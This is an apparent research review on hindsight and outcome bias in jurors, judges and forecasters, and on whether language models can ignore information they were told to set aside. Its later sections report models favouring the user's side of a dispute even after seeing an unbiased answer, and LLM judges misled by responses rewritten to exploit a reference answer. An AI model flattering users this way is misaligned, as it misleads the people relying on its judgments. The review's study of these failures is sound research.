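If fraud comes to light after an auditor has judged a company's accounts reliable, investors may sue, and the court has to decide whether the auditor's work was good enough at the time. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested whether instructions could make evaluators less harsh in such a case. Strongly worded instructions reduced the influence of the outcome. This is the best evidence that a warning can work in a legal setting.

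An earlier study, *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), reports similar results. Judges evaluating auditors were harsher when they knew of a bad outcome, but one method of reducing the bias made their evaluations essentially the same as those of judges who had not learned any outcome. Only one of several methods is credited with this effect, so the result needs to be replicated.

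In both studies, people rated the quality of the auditor's work. Such ratings can reflect outcome bias as well as hindsight bias, a distinction that *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* also draws for negligence cases. An instruction could reduce outcome bias without reducing hindsight bias.

Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposes that jurors feel bad when they hear about the losses and treat the feeling as information about how blameworthy the auditor is. This mechanism has little to do with prediction. Jurors can recognise the feeling and discount it, but it is much harder for them to recognise that a clue in the accounts seems important only because they know about the fraud.

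### Seeing both outcomes

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, the philosopher Markus Kneer and the legal scholar Izabela Skoczeń examined several of these judgments together in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In the first, 169 participants read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in earlier years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

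Participants who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms. Russel had less reason to believe there wouldn't be one. They also judged her more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment. A statistical analysis suggested that the outcome affected blame mainly through participants' judgments of what she had reason to believe and how negligent she was. About two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct. So even jurors who estimated the risk perfectly might want to punish her more because people had died.

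Both groups in this experiment were told an outcome. Reading that the river had stayed low may have lowered one group's estimates, so the difference between the groups may be larger than it would have been if that group had been told no outcome.

In the second experiment, 84 people read both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. The effect on blame fell from d = 0.70 to 0.49, and the effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. About 80% gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five points of each other on a 100-point scale. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people do not, on reflection, think an outcome should change the earlier probability, so the effect in the first experiment is an error by people's own standards. The result is good evidence against the idea that people just mean something else by "probability", but it is less conclusive than it looks, because anyone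 who sees two nearly identical stories can tell what the experimenter is comparing and may want to appear consistent.

Kneer and Skoczeń's third experiment bears on Mandel's proposal to split patent decisions. They asked 175 people to estimate the probability of a flood before learning the outcome, and again afterward. The effects were slightly, but not significantly, smaller than in the first experiment. Recording an early judgment does not seem to be enough if people may revise it once they know the outcome. A split decision would work better if the first answer were binding, or if the people who gave it never learned the outcome.

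In later experiments, asking people to consider other outcomes helped somewhat, but expert testimony about how probable the harm had been before it happened worked best. In the Duluth case, an expert's figure would have settled the verdict, since the probability was the only number missing from the calculation. But this remedy replaces the jurors' estimate instead of correcting it, and the expert may also be biased by knowing the outcome. For example, a physician who testifies that a colleague should have seen a tumour has already seen the later X-ray.

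### Why some instructions worked

| Study | Who judged | Instruction or remedy | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin and Rachlinski | Undergraduates as jurors | Reminder about hindsight, request to imagine other outcomes | Probability and liability | No detectable change |
| Mandel | Mock jurors | Warning based on model jury instructions | Whether an invention was obvious | No improvement |
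| Clarkson and colleagues | Evaluators of an auditor | Strongly worded instructions | Quality of the auditor's judgment | Smaller outcome effect |
| The 1997 audit study | Judges | One of several methods | Auditor's performance | About the same as with no outcome |
| Rachlinski and colleagues | Judges | Ordinary legal standard | Whether police had probable cause | Similar rulings with and without the outcome |

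The strength of the wording could explain part of this pattern. The judge in Duluth made a polite request, while Clarkson and colleagues found their improvement using strong language. But Mandel's instructions also named the bias explicitly, and Fischhoff's laboratory warning was as thorough as any of these, so firmness and detail cannot fully explain the pattern.

The participants' role explains even less of the variation in results. Judges resisted the influence of knowing the outcome when they ruled on searches but not when they assessed negligence, and the judges in the 1997 study needed help to evaluate auditors fairly.

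The type of response fits the results better. Someone who still thinks a fraud was easy to foresee can decide not to hold it against the auditor if told firmly enough. A judge can likewise apply the law on searches without relying on an estimate of what the police would find. But people can't choose how likely a flood seems or how obvious an invention looks. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their cases, participants and instructions, and no single experiment compares a weak and a strong warning on both kinds of judgment.

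If it is right, firm instructions could lead jurors to discount every bad outcome out of leniency and excuse auditors who really were careless, even as their ratings look less biased. A smaller outcome effect is therefore an improvement only if the ratings move towards those of people who never learned the outcome, which is the comparison the 1997 study made.

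## What reduces the bias

A warning tells people to correct a judgment but gives them nothing new to base the correction on. Other remedies give people reasons for a different answer, stop them from believing the answer they have heard, or keep them from learning the answer.

### Giving reasons for another outcome

After his warnings failed, Fischhoff suggested that people ask themselves, whenever they receive information, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" For example, someone who reads that absinthe is a liqueur would imagine reading that it is a precious stone. If that would have been just as easy to accept, they probably didn't know the answer. Asking this also leads them to reconsider whatever made the wrong answer plausible. Fischhoff called this the best advice he could give, but he had no evidence that it worked.

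His question is a form of considering the opposite, the remedy researchers recommend most often, according to *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002). Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied it in 1977 with people who had learned the results of scientific experiments. Sanna and colleagues say the strategy can weaken hindsight bias in such studies but does not eliminate it.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) tested the strategy on 194 neuropsychologists, using a case history with three possible diagnoses (Roese and Vohs give alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease as examples). A foresight group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Three hindsight groups were each told that a different diagnosis was correct. According to Roese and Vohs, some participants also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be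 true, and they showed less hindsight bias. Despite the paper's title, Roese and Vohs report that the bias did not disappear.

Three features of this task may explain why it worked better than a warning. Participants had to give reasons, whereas Fischhoff, in his full warning, and the judge in the Duluth experiment only asked people to think of some. The neuropsychologists also gave a reason for every diagnosis, including the correct one, so the task did not hint at which estimate they should lower. Finally, their reasons all concerned the same evidence. Someone who explains why a patient's confusion could be a sign of alcohol withdrawal finds another way to read the case history without changing any of its facts.

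According to Roese and Vohs, considering the opposite brings back information that the known outcome had pushed out of mind and keeps people from settling on the first explanation they find. Roese and Vohs give the example of an accountant auditing a company who considers which other business decisions could have produced the same accounts and which could have produced very different ones.

The neuropsychologists showed the bias despite their training. The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Roese and Vohs note that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts in their meta-analysis, but that Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relationship between expertise and bias.

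### How asking for more reasons can backfire

Sanna and colleagues expected ten reasons to help less than one because of an experiment that Norbert Schwarz and others had published in 1991. In it, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. Although they had more examples in mind, they had struggled to find them and apparently concluded that there could not be many. When people could blame the struggle on distracting background music, the pattern reversed.

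Sanna and colleagues applied this idea to Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. In the more informative of their two experiments, 79 students read the passage. Some read no outcome, while the others learned either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had. Some of the informed students had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won. All the informed students then estimated the probability they would have given the reported outcome if they had not known it.

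| Group | People | Mean probability of victory | Difference from uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 19 | 48.3% | |
| Outcome, no thoughts | 20 | 58.2% | +9.9 points |
| Outcome, two thoughts | 19 | 54.3% | +6.0 points |
| Outcome, ten thoughts | 21 | 68.0% | +19.7 points |

Asking students for ten thoughts doubled the bias. They produced 8.8 on average and rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for students asked to list two.

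The result for students who listed two thoughts is less clear. Their estimates did not differ significantly from those of the uninformed group or from those of informed students who listed nothing. Sanna and colleagues take the first comparison as a sign that a few thoughts reduce the bias. But going by the standard errors, listing two thoughts could have lowered the estimates by as much as 13 points, which would more than remove the bias, or raised them by as much as 5.

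The comparison is also a problem, because none of the uninformed students listed any thoughts. Writing down two ways the Gurkhas could win might make a British victory seem less likely even to someone who has never heard the result. The students who listed two thoughts may therefore have moved closer to the uninformed group because they had partly persuaded themselves, without recovering their earlier view. An uninformed group that did the same task would show how much of the change came from persuasion.

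The other experiment, with 56 students, had similar results. Students who did not know who had won put the chance of winning at 55% for the side they had to rate. Students who knew that this side had lost put it at 45% after listing two thoughts and 24% after trying to list ten. However, the experimenters asked the informed students how likely it was that the war could have turned out differently, not what they would have estimated without knowing the result. A student could believe that the losers never had much of a chance and still remember that the passage had made the outcome look uncertain.

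#### Difficulty or poor reasons?

People who have to list ten reasons may lose confidence because their last few reasons are bad, rather than because finding them was hard. Sanna and colleagues report a correlation of .78 between how difficult students found the task and how probable they thought the known outcome had been. This does not settle which explanation is right, because the calculation combined students who listed two thoughts with those who listed ten. The two groups differed on both measures, so a correlation would appear even if difficulty had no effect of its own.

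Later experiments separate the two explanations better. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz asked people to list either four or 12 thoughts about how a college football game or the contest between Bush and Gore could have turned out differently. Listing 12 thoughts increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge, whose bias tended to decrease. Poor reasons alone cannot easily explain this difference, since both groups had to list 12 thoughts. Roese and Vohs add that the effects disappear when experimenters lead people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

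In one experiment in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely than people who kept their brows relaxed. Frowning can make a task feel harder without requiring people to think of more reasons, so this result also supports the explanation based on difficulty.

The kind of reason may also matter. Roese and Vohs warn that imagining a different past can increase hindsight bias if it supplies a good explanation for what happened. A person who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won" has found a cause for the defeat, which makes it seem more predictable. Some of the thoughts that Sanna and colleagues collected were like this. One student wrote that the losing army could have won with more fighters, which is also a reason why it lost. A long list of such thoughts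 could make the outcome look inevitable even if the list were easy to write. The neuropsychologists' task carried less of this risk because they had to explain how another diagnosis fitted the case as it stood.

Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the research on difficulty implies that the right number depends on the person and the question. A specialist might easily think of five explanations for a patient's symptoms, while a juror might struggle to think of two.

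### Reasons that somebody else supplies

When someone else gives people reasons why an outcome could have been different, they do not have to search for those reasons themselves, so they should be less likely to treat difficulty in finding them as evidence that the outcome was inevitable. In a lawsuit over an accident or a failed investment, the defence lawyer can provide the reasons.

Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, tested whether a defence lawyer's closing argument could reduce hindsight bias. They showed each of 147 college students one of three videotaped versions of the closing arguments in a commercial lawsuit: a foresight version, an ordinary hindsight version, and a hindsight version in which the defence lawyer used a strategy for reducing the bias. The strategy reduced the bias, though Stallard and Worthington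 do not claim that it eliminated it. In a 1999 erratum, they corrected one variable in a table of their results.

A later account of mock trials gives an idea of what such a strategy can contain. Pitera (2006) found that fewer mock jurors decided that the defendant had been negligent when the defence combined several elements:

- a plausible alternative to what had happened
- information that nobody could have foreseen and that became available only afterwards
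- repeated appeals to concentrate on the period before the outcome
- explicit cautions against "Monday-morning quarterbacking", an American expression for criticising a decision after seeing how it turned out.

Merrie Jo Pitera runs a company that sells jury research to lawyers, and she appears to be the Merrie Jo Stallard of the 1998 paper, so her account may not be independent evidence. It also reports only that fewer jurors found negligence, which is an effect any convincing defence has. Stallard and Worthington's experiment is more useful because it included a foresight condition, which let them check whether jurors' judgments moved towards those of people who did not know the outcome.

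Neither source shows which part of a defence reduces the bias. Pitera's lawyers named the bias and offered a rival account of the events. Stallard and Worthington tested one complete strategy against an ordinary closing argument, so their design cannot separate the effects of the strategy's parts. Plain warnings failed in other experiments, which makes the rival account the more likely cause. Pitera reports that single warnings had not been effective in earlier research, but her lawyers urged jurors several times to concentrate on the period before the outcome, and the repetition may have helped.

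Lowe and Reckers (1994) come closer to testing the content of the alternatives by itself. They gave jurors evaluating an auditor's decision other outcomes that could have followed from it, so the jurors did not have to think of any themselves. This matters for people who know little about auditing and might otherwise take their own lack of ideas as a sign that the company's failure had been obvious. Roese and Vohs list the experiment, along with studies of political analysis, legal judgments and historical events, as support for considering the opposite.

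#### Naming the bias and competing with the answer

Suppose a juror thinks that a company's accounts had made its collapse look 60% likely. She learns from a warning that 60% is too high, but not by how much, and the accounts still look the same to her.

If a lawyer shows her that a temporary shortage of parts could also explain the falling sales, she will read the accounts differently. Her estimate may drop to 45% without her deliberately correcting it. She doesn't have to accept that she is biased, or even know that hindsight bias exists.

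A weakness of competing content is that its strength need not match the size of the bias. If an uninformed person would have put the probability of collapse at 50%, a skilful lawyer's explanation may move the juror too far, to 20%, while a poor lawyer's may leave her at 60%. A warning at least refers to the quantity she is supposed to estimate, whereas a rival account only gives her another reason to consider. Sanna and colleagues found no reversal of the bias among students who listed two thoughts, but no professional was trying to persuade those students to reach a particular verdict.

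Researchers could separate the effects of a warning and a rival account by giving some jurors the warning, some the account, some both and some neither. They would also need jurors who did not know the outcome, with and without the account, to see how persuasive it is in foresight. If the account lowered everybody's estimates by 15 points, the informed jurors' estimates would look more reasonable, but the gap between informed and uninformed jurors, which is the hindsight bias, would be unchanged.

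Looking at similar cases can also weaken the influence of a known outcome. If 40 companies had equally worrying accounts and only four collapsed, those figures are a better guide to how likely a collapse was than any story about the one in court. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, points out that official inquiries often examine events that have no comparable group, such as a surprise attack or an unusual disaster. Investigators can then see the signs that preceded the event but cannot easily count how often similar signs were not followed by one.

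### When people stop believing the answer

Discrediting an answer removes people's reason for thinking it was obvious, whereas considering the opposite leaves them still believing the answer. The two best-known experiments on discrediting seem to disagree. Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981) got people to disregard discredited trivia answers, but participants in Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) continued to believe they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones after learning that their feedback was invented.

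The results conflict less than this suggests, because in both experiments one way of discrediting the information failed and another worked. Part of the difference may therefore come from how thoroughly the experimenters discredited the information.

More of the difference may come from what people did with the information before it was withdrawn. Someone who hears that she is good at recognising genuine suicide notes may look for an explanation and remember that friends often confide in her. When the experimenter withdraws the feedback, that memory is still true and still seems relevant. A trivia answer needs no such explanation, so someone who reads that absinthe is a liqueur and later learns that the answer sheet was unreliable has few supporting beliefs to give up.

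Another difference is that participants in the trivia experiment had answered the questions before they saw the answers, so they had an earlier response to remember. The people who judged suicide notes had probably never thought about their ability at this unusual task, so without the feedback they had to form a new opinion of it. The explanations they had just thought of were the easiest material to use.

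If this is correct, discrediting an outcome should work less well on Fischhoff's historical passages than on his quiz. Readers who learned that the British had won also came to think the officers' caution was important, and they might still think so after hearing that the report was a mistake. An experimenter could test this by asking half the readers to explain the British victory before withdrawing the report. Those readers should find it harder to return to the uninformed estimate.

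### Records made beforehand

*Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that instructing a jury doesn't help and that people have to write their predictions down in advance. The essay doesn't test this, but the memory experiments support part of it. When people could still remember their estimates accurately, they had little room to misremember them. A written record lets people check what they predicted even after they have forgotten it.

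Writing down a prediction helps only if somebody consults the record, because making a prediction does not protect a person's later judgments, as Kneer and Skoczeń found in a study using flood estimates. If a colleague asks a year later how risky a project had seemed, a manager who recorded a 30% chance of failure may forget to check the figure and answer 60%.

Predictions also exist only for questions that somebody thought to ask. The LessWrong essay mentions that the US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as if the problem had been the lack of that particular precaution. Even an authority that recorded all its forecasts might never have thought to estimate the probability of an attack with box-cutters, and its records would then not show how likely such an attack should have seemed.

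In 1987, M. F. Davies studied whether people could regain their earlier perspective using notes they had made before they knew an outcome, and reported a reduction in hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs treat this as evidence for considering the opposite, and both methods do draw attention to reasons for other outcomes. But with old notes, people don't have to struggle to produce a new list of reasons, and the outcome cannot have influenced what they wrote.

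In the example of the bet on the US election, if Peter had recorded his probability of 40%, he could see later that his view had changed, but not why. With a list of his clues from the summer, he could also see that his belief in Bush's charisma was new.

Notes that someone wrote at the time may reduce the influence of the outcome when others judge what that person knew. Gordon discusses fraud cases in which investors accuse a company's managers of having known that their public statements were false. Gordon thinks written notes from the time are probably less open to misinterpretation than other evidence, but knew of no experiment on the question. A reader who knows that the company failed may still focus on the one worried sentence in a long, otherwise cheerful memo.

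### Keeping the answer from people

Gordon compares hindsight to an optical illusion. Once people have connected an outcome to its apparent causes, they cannot stop seeing the connections, even if they know these are misleading. The surest remedy is therefore to get a blinded estimate from someone who has never learned the outcome.

Gordon describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers. The trainees receive intelligence reports very similar to those available before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, changed only enough to hide their origin. They then estimate how likely an attack is. Israelis commonly regard the failure to predict that war as a serious intelligence blunder. Although the officers study its lessons, the trainees fail to predict the attack year after year.

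This suggests that the attack was harder to foresee than it later seemed. The evidence is informal, because Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures. Trainees may also miss signs that experienced analysts would notice. But the people who prepared the exercise knew about the war and could easily have chosen too many reports that pointed to it. If they did, the attack would have been easier to predict, which makes the trainees' failure more striking.

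The same method could help in the medical lawsuit over the missed tumour. A court could send the earlier X-ray to 20 radiologists, mixed with ordinary X-rays from other patients, instead of asking a physician who has seen the later one. If three of them found the tumour, the court would have an estimate of how visible it had been, without asking anyone to imagine knowing less than they do. Mixing the X-rays is important because a radiologist who receives a single image from a lawyer can guess that something is wrong with it.

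Courts cannot use this method for every decision. As Pitera notes, jurors almost always hear about the bad outcome before they hear the evidence, and even a carefully edited account would leave them wondering why there was a trial. Somebody also has to know the outcome to decide whether the defendant caused any harm. But a court can have people who don't know the outcome estimate how foreseeable it was, and have others decide the rest.

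Hiding the outcome from a reviewer can fail to remove the bias if the people who select the evidence know the outcome. For example, a lawyer who knows that a crack caused a bridge to collapse may send an engineer 12 of the 400 photographs that the original inspector had, including eight that show the crack. Even without knowing about the collapse, the engineer will probably see the danger at once. To prevent this, the court would need to provide all 400 photographs or have someone who does not know about the collapse choose a sample.

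## Language models told to ignore information

The judge in an AI debate is often a language model, and a blinded estimate is much easier to get from a model than from a person. A researcher can ask a model a question, delete the unwanted information from the prompt, and ask the same model again in a new conversation. The second, blinded run gives each judgment its own baseline, which the hypothetical design cannot do for people.

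This works only for information in the prompt. Models also learn facts during training, and deleting words from a prompt does not remove those.

### Race and gender

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used blinded copies to test whether models can ignore information when asked. They gave 65 scenarios to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each scenario ended in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" always favoured that person. Eight versions of each scenario described men and women of four racial groups. A ninth, for the blinded copy, omitted race and gender and called the person "they".

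Christian and Mazor measured the responses in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

response = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

Responses are in logits. A response of 0 means both answers are equally likely, 1 means a 73% chance of "yes", and 3 means 95%. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average absolute difference between a model's responses and those of its blinded copy.

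| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question: what would you have decided without knowing? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A rewritten scenario without race or gender, after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from its blinded answers. Asking what it would have decided without knowing moved them furthest, and that wording is almost the same as in Fischhoff's hypothetical design.

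The first three instructions partly reduced the differences between racial and gender groups, although both models still favoured Black people. An instruction can reduce these differences while moving the model's responses further from those of its blinded copy. Suppose the blinded copy's response to a loan application is −1, and the full version gives −0.5 for one group and +0.5 for another. If an instruction raises both to 4, the model treats the groups equally, but it will almost certainly approve a loan that its blinded copy would probably have refused. Christian and Mazor found shifts of this kind. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender made "yes" much more likely, especially where the blinded copy leaned towards "no".

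Some instructions reversed a model's preference. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender. Fischhoff had cautioned his participants against this kind of overcorrection.

In the last row of the table, the model first saw the full scenario. The researchers then inserted a correct rewrite without race or gender, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to consider only that text, though the original remained in the conversation. Race and gender no longer had a detectable effect, but the answers were still far from those of the blinded copy.

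The distances in the table are hard to translate into practical harm. For example, moving from 99% to 99.99% is a change of 4.6 logits but leaves the decision the same. Part of each distance may also come from the wording of the instruction, since a hypothetical question could make "yes" more likely even in a scenario with no race or gender to ignore. Giving the blinded copy the same instruction would show how much of the distance the wording explains.

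### The user's side of a dispute

Christian and Mazor's second experiment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up, and always included both parties' full accounts. Only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. If a model's answers depended only on content, its support for a position would be the same under either label.

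Qwen supported a position by 16.10 logits more when it was the user's, and GPT-4.1 by 9.34. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits when it was given instructions, but instructions had more effect on GPT-4.1. Its bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when it was asked to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it did not know. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

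### Asking a blinded copy

The models also received a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told only not to discriminate. The prompts they sent often still revealed a person's gender. GPT-4.1 never named race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them, and Qwen left them in 78%.

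Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the blinded prompts themselves, gave them to a copy of each model, and showed each model its copy's answer. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone or with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. Neither model had to become better at ignoring the information, because the copy never received it. The remedy does require someone to know what to delete from the prompt.

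In the disputes, some bias towards the user remained. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer supported the user and 76% when it did not. The figures for Qwen were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy because the model had access to an unbiased answer. The data do not establish this, since the model may have combined the copy's answer with everything else in the prompt, including the label that had biased it before.

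Both models are much less capable than today's best models, and they had to reply in one word without reasoning first. The experiments also do not measure hindsight bias, because the information to be ignored was a person's race or a user's opinion rather than a known outcome or correct answer. The models' failure to reproduce a less informed judgment is closer to the curse of knowledge.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

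Researchers testing how well models forecast would like to use questions about past events, because they can score the forecasts at once. But a model may have learned the results in training. One solution is simulated ignorance, in which the prompt tells the model to use only what it could have known before some earlier date.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models could ignore information when told to. They used yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the prompt told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. The answers to 201 questions were known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to another 276 became known only after every model's training data had ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both sets equally well.

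Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores .25. The models did better on the older questions, and the instruction removed 48% of this advantage. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data contains much more about elections and wars than about company figures.

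The older questions might simply have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues looked at forecasts that Metaculus users had made in the first two weeks of each question. These scored .232 on the older set and .243 on the newer one, so people found the two about equally hard. The models averaged .11 and .24. (Li and colleagues label the .11 as simulated ignorance, but the gap of .13 fits their results without the instruction better. About half of it is .07, which is roughly the gap they report with the instruction.)

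A comparison of two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024, gave a similar result. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored .136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored .204. On questions answered after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

These figures allow a rough comparison with people. If learning an outcome moves every forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². A fall from .24 to .17 gives a w of about .16, compared with about .20 for Fischhoff's quiz participants. However, the models had probably not learned every result, so w may be much larger for the results they had learned.

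*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to find questions for which a model may have stored a result. The query names a company and a date, and the only valid answers are "up", "down" and "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" is the model's Lookahead Propensity. A value near one suggests that the model has stored a result, although it may be the wrong one. Repeating the test of simulated ignorance only on questions with a high value would show more clearly what the instruction to ignore information can do.

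Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect whether it used information it was told to ignore. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and checked the text for facts from after the cutoff. More than 98% of the responses contained none, yet the advantage on older questions remained. The advantage was larger for models trained to reason at length before answering (.097) than for the others (.067).

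This experiment is closer to hindsight bias than the work on race and gender is, because the model has learned a real outcome and has to forecast as if it had not. But the baseline comes from different questions. The model also learned the outcome in training, whereas a debate judge reads the proposed answer in its prompt, where somebody could delete it.

### When a different instruction helps

Models set facts aside more successfully when a question is directly about them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their training had ended earlier. The models changed their answers as intended on about 82.5% of factual questions, such as who the US president was, and on 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but on only 19.2% of questions where an event after the cutoff mattered indirectly. For example, a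 model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, since nobody knew in 2018 that a pandemic would delay them, but it can still answer 2021 without mentioning the pandemic.

Reasoning helped on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded on about 71%, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. The task differs from forecasting, where the results seem to contradict this. A model that reasons can work out the date of the Olympics afresh from a simple rule, but no rule gives the right probability for a ceasefire, and a small bias from knowing the result is hard to notice.

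The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models, before answering, to restate their cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts from before it, with dates. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 66.4%, while an ordinary request to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%. Restating the cutoff alone produced most of the gain. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up the later facts the model is supposed to avoid.

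These success rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on only 14% to 20% of the indirect questions. Asai and colleagues used one of the same instructions on a selection of questions from the same collection and started from a much higher figure. They also built a new test from 900 historical events, on which their combined method raised a Llama model's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. The correct answer to every question with a cutoff was that the event had not happened, so a prompt that just made the model deny more events would also have scored well. Adding events from before the cutoff would rule this out.

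### A direct test of hindsight bias

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applied the hypothetical design to language models, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In an invented example, a model reads that a boy left his ice cream in the sun and estimates the probability that it melted. In a separate conversation, the model is told that the ice cream melted, and it must ignore this and reconstruct its prediction from the situation alone. Because the first estimate comes from the same model without knowledge of the outcome, the difference between the two estimates measures hindsight bias as this literature defines it.

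Jhang found no positive bias in any of the four configurations tested, which were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning settings. On average, their reconstructed estimates were slightly lower than the blinded ones, by 1.9 percentage points for Gemini on the low setting and 4.0 on the high setting. Fischhoff's participants had been about 10 points too high on correct answers.

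The request to ignore the outcome explains only part of this. When Jhang removed the request but kept the retrospective question, Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points, which suggests that the request had lowered them. Gemini's estimates on the high setting rose by only 0.85 points and remained about 3 points below the blinded estimates. The wording of the retrospective question may have lowered them. The situations also come from a public dataset, which the models may have seen in training.

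Jhang's study is the best available evidence on hindsight bias in recent models, and it counts against assuming that they share the human error. It does not show that models can reproduce the judgment they would have made without knowing the outcome, because Jhang averaged differences that could be positive or negative, so large errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Christian and Mazor averaged the size of the errors regardless of direction, which is one reason their results look much worse. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues in which models changed their judgments of clinical timelines after seeing later data, in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Medical records give a model much more to reinterpret than a one-sentence story does.

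### Asking for several estimates

Jhang mainly tested whether asking for several estimates reduces bias. People are sometimes more accurate when they average two of their own estimates. In Jhang's version, the model gives five estimates in one response and assigns each a weight, and the researcher calculates the weighted average. Jhang asked one model how likely it was that a particular keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

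In the hindsight task, this format brought Gemini's estimates on the high setting closer to the blinded ones, from 4.0 points below to 0.5 above, but it did not work consistently. On the low setting the change was smaller and did not hold up once Jhang allowed for a missing response. In a related task, the prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and asked only how probable it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates in that task increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and reduced that of Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2.

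Later experiments on other models investigated the source of such changes. On probability problems with a known solution, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 points. Taking an unweighted average of the same responses changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself had changed what the models wrote. Jhang also points out that five estimates in one response depend on each other, since each one is generated from a context that includes the earlier ones. Using five separate conversations would avoid this dependence, but the estimates still wouldn't be blind if every conversation contained the outcome.

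### Judges with a reference answer

A model that grades other models' work often receives the correct answer as an aid. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied forecasting) tested how such aids affect a judge's scores. The team collected 1,056 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response, and had six models score them with and without a reference answer or a rubric (a list of grading criteria).

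All six judges did better with reference answers on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Another model then rewrote the weaker responses to exploit the reference or the rubric, with instructions to keep their meaning. On these rewritten pairs, DeepSeek-V3, which had gained 4.7 points from the reference, did 1.7 points worse with it than without it.

In a second set of 400 harder tasks, Li and colleagues looked for particular errors:

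- Judges rewarded responses that copied the style of the reference, such as a mathematical solution full of "therefore" and "let x be".
- They marked down valid solutions that took a different route from the reference.
- Background about a fictional character led them to reward behaviour that fitted a stereotype but not the scene.
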